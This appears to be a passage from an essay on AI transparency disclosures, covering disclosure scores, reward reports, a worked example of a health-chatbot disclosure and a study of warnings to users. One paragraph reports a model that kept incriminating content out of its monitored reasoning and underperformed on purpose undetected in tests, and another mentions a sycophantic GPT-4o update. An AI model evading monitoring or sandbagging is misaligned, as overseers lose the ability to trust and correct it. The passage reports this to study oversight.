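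Companies disclose least about the parts of their work that matter most for a feedback loop. On average they earned 67% of the points for rules of model behaviour, but 31% for how they acquire training data, 29% for the model's impact and 25% for how people use it. The questions about acquiring data cover which products supply user data, how the company tells users about this, and what instructions it gives to people who write training data, among other topics. OpenAI earned one of the 12 points for acquiring data and Anthropic earned three. These scores are for OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, which newer models have since replaced.

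A company could score 100 without testing any of the six assumptions about people. The closest questions are whether it publishes an assessment of the model's benefits and whether it summarises user feedback. None is specifically about whether it has measured changes in users' beliefs, skills or standards. A company can sometimes even earn a point by disclosing that it lacks a piece of information and naming the firm that has it, which is reasonable in a measure of openness.

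### Reward reports

A datasheet describes what a dataset contains and how it was collected, while a model card describes how well a model performs and for what purposes. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022) argue in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* that neither of these older documents is enough for a system that changes the world it learns from. They developed an idea from an earlier policy paper, *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022).

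Gilbert and colleagues think model cards would leave gaps even if a developer published a new one after every update. A model card does not record why the designers chose a particular training goal, what they expected to happen, or what evidence would make them reconsider. Users may also see the same interface for months while the model behind it changes.

A reward report has six parts:

- system details, including who runs the system and for how long the current goal will apply
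- the intent of the training, including what the developer measures but leaves out of the reward
- the institutions and people affected, and how they can contest a decision
- the implementation, including how often the developer retrains the system and on which data
- the evaluation, including any surprises since release
- maintenance, with a log of changes and a list of events that would trigger a new review

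The log matters most because it lets readers compare what the developer expected with what happened. Gilbert and colleagues distinguish behaviour feedback, in which a system is updated on data from its users, from exogenous feedback, in which the system changes the wider world. A chatbot, for example, may change how people write or search the web. They consider exogenous feedback unavoidable, since no developer can represent the whole world in a reward function.

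As an example, they worked with the designers of BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022. Meta designed it to learn from users' feedback but not from unhelpful or dangerous responses. The report raises questions such as how often Meta would retrain the model, which outputs would make the designers take it offline, and who could veto its public operation. The paper includes examples like this one but no experiment on whether writing such a report leads developers to make better decisions.

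### A disclosure for an imagined chatbot

A short disclosure along these lines might look like this for a health chatbot with 2 million users, written in June by the company that runs it:

> Every month we retrain the chatbot to give answers like those that earned a thumbs-up the month before. Users rate about 2% of answers, or 200,000 a month, and 90% of the ratings are thumbs-up. The conversations contain our earlier models' answers, so the data depend on those models. We treat a thumbs-up as a sign of a good answer. In May, doctors checked a random sample of 1,000 rated answers. Users had given a thumbs-up to 819 of the 900 correct answers and 84 of the 100 wrong ones. We assume, but have not tested, that users who never rate answers want the same things as users who do. The chatbot does worst on drug interactions, where 20% of its answers are wrong, and we do not know how often users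 act on them. We will keep 20,000 randomly chosen users on the January version until July, then ask them and a sample of other users what they did when they were last ill, and publish the answers. We will stop retraining if doctors find errors in more than 12% of a monthly sample, and our medical director can stop it at any time.

An outsider could start with the doctors' figures. Of all the answers, 90% were correct, compared with 90.7% of those that got a thumbs-up (819 of 903). A thumbs-up is therefore almost no evidence that an answer is right, and the outsider can ask why the company trains on it. The sample is also too small to be sure that users prefer correct answers. They approved of 91% of the correct answers and 84% of the wrong ones, but with only 100 wrong answers, the seven-point gap could be due to chance.

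The 2% figure means that 98% of answers have no rating. If 90% of the ratings are favourable, the share of all answers that would please their users could be anywhere from 1.8% to 99.8%. The true share is surely far from both extremes, but the ratings alone can't narrow the range. The company could narrow it by asking a random sample of users to rate their answers, as long as most of them agreed to do so.

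The promise to stop retraining is hard to assess because the company didn't say how many answers the doctors check each month. If they check 200 and the true error rate stays at 10%, the measured rate will exceed 12% by chance about one month in seven. A larger sample would cause fewer false alarms and be less likely to miss a real rise in errors.

In July, the 20,000 users on the January version will serve as a comparison group. If the company surveys a much larger number of other users and nearly everyone replies, it could detect a difference of about one percentage point in the share who saw a doctor. If July passes without the promised results, an outsider can also ask the company what happened.

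### What no disclosure could show

The imagined company could admit that it had not tested whether silent users resemble raters only because it had noticed the assumption. OpenAI's release checks for the April 2025 GPT-4o update did not test specifically for sycophancy, so even an honest list of its assumptions might not have mentioned the problem. Revising the list regularly helps, as do outside readers, who may notice an assumption that everyone inside the company shares.

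A disclosure also can't include the result of a comparison that nobody made. More accuracy figures can't replace that comparison, because forecasts can pass the calibration tests that Perdomo describes while shaping the outcomes they predict. Even the imagined company's comparison of its January and June versions would miss any effect that both versions have.

Developers may also be unable to disclose why their own model gives an answer, because they haven't been able to find out. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor this reasoning for signs of trouble. But OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in it. In tests that pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could underperform on purpose without being detected. The test conditions were artificial, and developers have other methods, such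 as analyzing a model's internal workings.

In September 2026 OpenAI revised the card to state more clearly that finding no failures in its tests does not establish reliability across settings. The same limit applies to other developers' cards.

Publishing the rules can also change how people behave. In the experiments by Treiman and colleagues, people made different choices when they knew they were training an AI. Similarly, borrowers who know a lender's threshold may pay to reach it. The imagined chatbot would have the same problem. If its answers about one medicine receive 400 ratings a month, 100 people could add another 400 by rating four answers each, and so supply half of the new total. The company could keep its filters against such campaigns secret, but outsiders could not then check whether the filters also remove honest complaints.

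Whose preferences should count is a question of values, so more information can't settle it. Carroll and colleagues imagine that Alice asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, then later asks it to help her order some. A developer can disclose that its assistant follows the most recent request, but can't prove that this is right. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic because people often help each other acceptably without a theory of whose wishes come first. A developer can at least reveal who made the choice and how users can object, which is the purpose of a reward report's section on institutions.

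### Telling users about known failures

Disclosures meant for a system's users are easier to test. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) asked each of 225 people to spot fake hotel reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. In each task, some people worked alone, some saw a simulated AI's answers, and some saw those answers and a warning whenever a case was of a kind the AI often got wrong.

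Everyone who saw the AI's answers was told that it was 90% accurate. Of the 30 cases each person judged, the AI got 19 of the 20 ordinary ones right, but only two of five in one weak area and one of five in another. The warnings gave the AI's accuracy for that type of case or named the categories it confused.

In the review and bird tasks, people who got the warnings were more accurate than people who worked alone. But they were not significantly more accurate overall than people who saw the AI's answers without warnings, which is the comparison that tests the effect of the warnings. Each group had only about 25 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. In the satellite task, where people were already about 90% accurate without help, the three groups did not differ significantly.

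The warning helped most clearly with two similar species of woodpecker, which the AI confused four times out of five. People who saw the AI's answers without the warning identified these birds less accurately than people who worked alone. Those who also got the warning did significantly better than those who saw only the answers, so the warning seems to have undone much of the harm.

The warnings worked less well when the task was spotting fake reviews. When a review had more than three exclamation marks, the AI was right only one time in five. Every review was either fake or genuine, so people could have been right four times in five by always reversing the AI's answer on these reviews. Yet the warnings made no significant difference there. Cabrera and colleagues think people did not know whether to overrule the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong. A warning may need to include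 advice on what to do, as well as how often the system fails.

The warnings also did not significantly change how much people said they trusted the AI, how helpful they found it, or how likely they were to use it again. A company that judged its warnings by a trust survey would therefore have missed the benefit with the woodpeckers.

These results are some evidence that short warnings help when they appear next to the case they apply to, but much weaker evidence that system cards do. Anthropic's card for Opus 5 is more than 190 pages long, and few users will have read it. A developer that retrains its model every month would also have to update the warnings, or users would keep distrusting the system where it had improved and trusting it where it had got worse.

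### Does partial disclosure help?

An incomplete disclosure can still help outsiders hold a developer to account. Outsiders can see that OpenAI changed how it describes its training data only because the company publishes a card for each model. Scoring by outsiders can also lead companies to disclose more. An earlier study found that 11 of 16 companies had published nothing about how they were meeting a promise to secure their models against theft. Wan and colleagues found that eight of the 13 companies they studied now disclose their security measures, and they credit the index with some of these disclosures. The two studies covered different sets of companies, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

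Partial disclosure also helps a developer's own staff. Someone who has to write down what result would count against an assumption may realise that the company has no way to detect that result, which is a good reason to set up a comparison group before release. Staff can benefit even if nobody outside the company reads the document, though a company can more easily ignore a document it never publishes.

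The main argument against partial disclosure is that people may take a short list of failures for a complete one. In the experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, people who were warned about some cases seemed to rely more on the AI in the other cases than people who got no warnings, though the difference was not clearly significant. This helped because the AI was right in about 95% of those other cases. With an incomplete list, the same habit would lead people to accept errors that the developer had not found.

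Companies also choose what to disclose, and some facts are riskier to disclose than others. Publishing a rule that a model should not encourage dependence is good publicity, while publishing a measurement of how many users have become dependent could lead to lawsuits. A long document full of safe disclosures may make a company look more open about the riskier facts than it is.

Whether a list of known failures helps more than it harms depends largely on what share of errors it covers. Suppose users of the health chatbot normally catch 30% of its errors. After the company publishes a list of weak areas, they catch 80% of errors in those areas but only 10% elsewhere, like the insurer's reviewers with a second AI. If the list covers half of all errors, users now catch 45%. If it covers a fifth, they catch 24%, less than they would without the list. With these numbers, the list helps only if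 it covers more than about 29% of errors.

A developer can estimate this share by having experts check a random sample of new answers and counting how many of the errors fall in the listed areas. It could then publish the estimate next to the list, so users know how much the list leaves out. For a chatbot that changes every month, the developer would have to repeat the check after each update.
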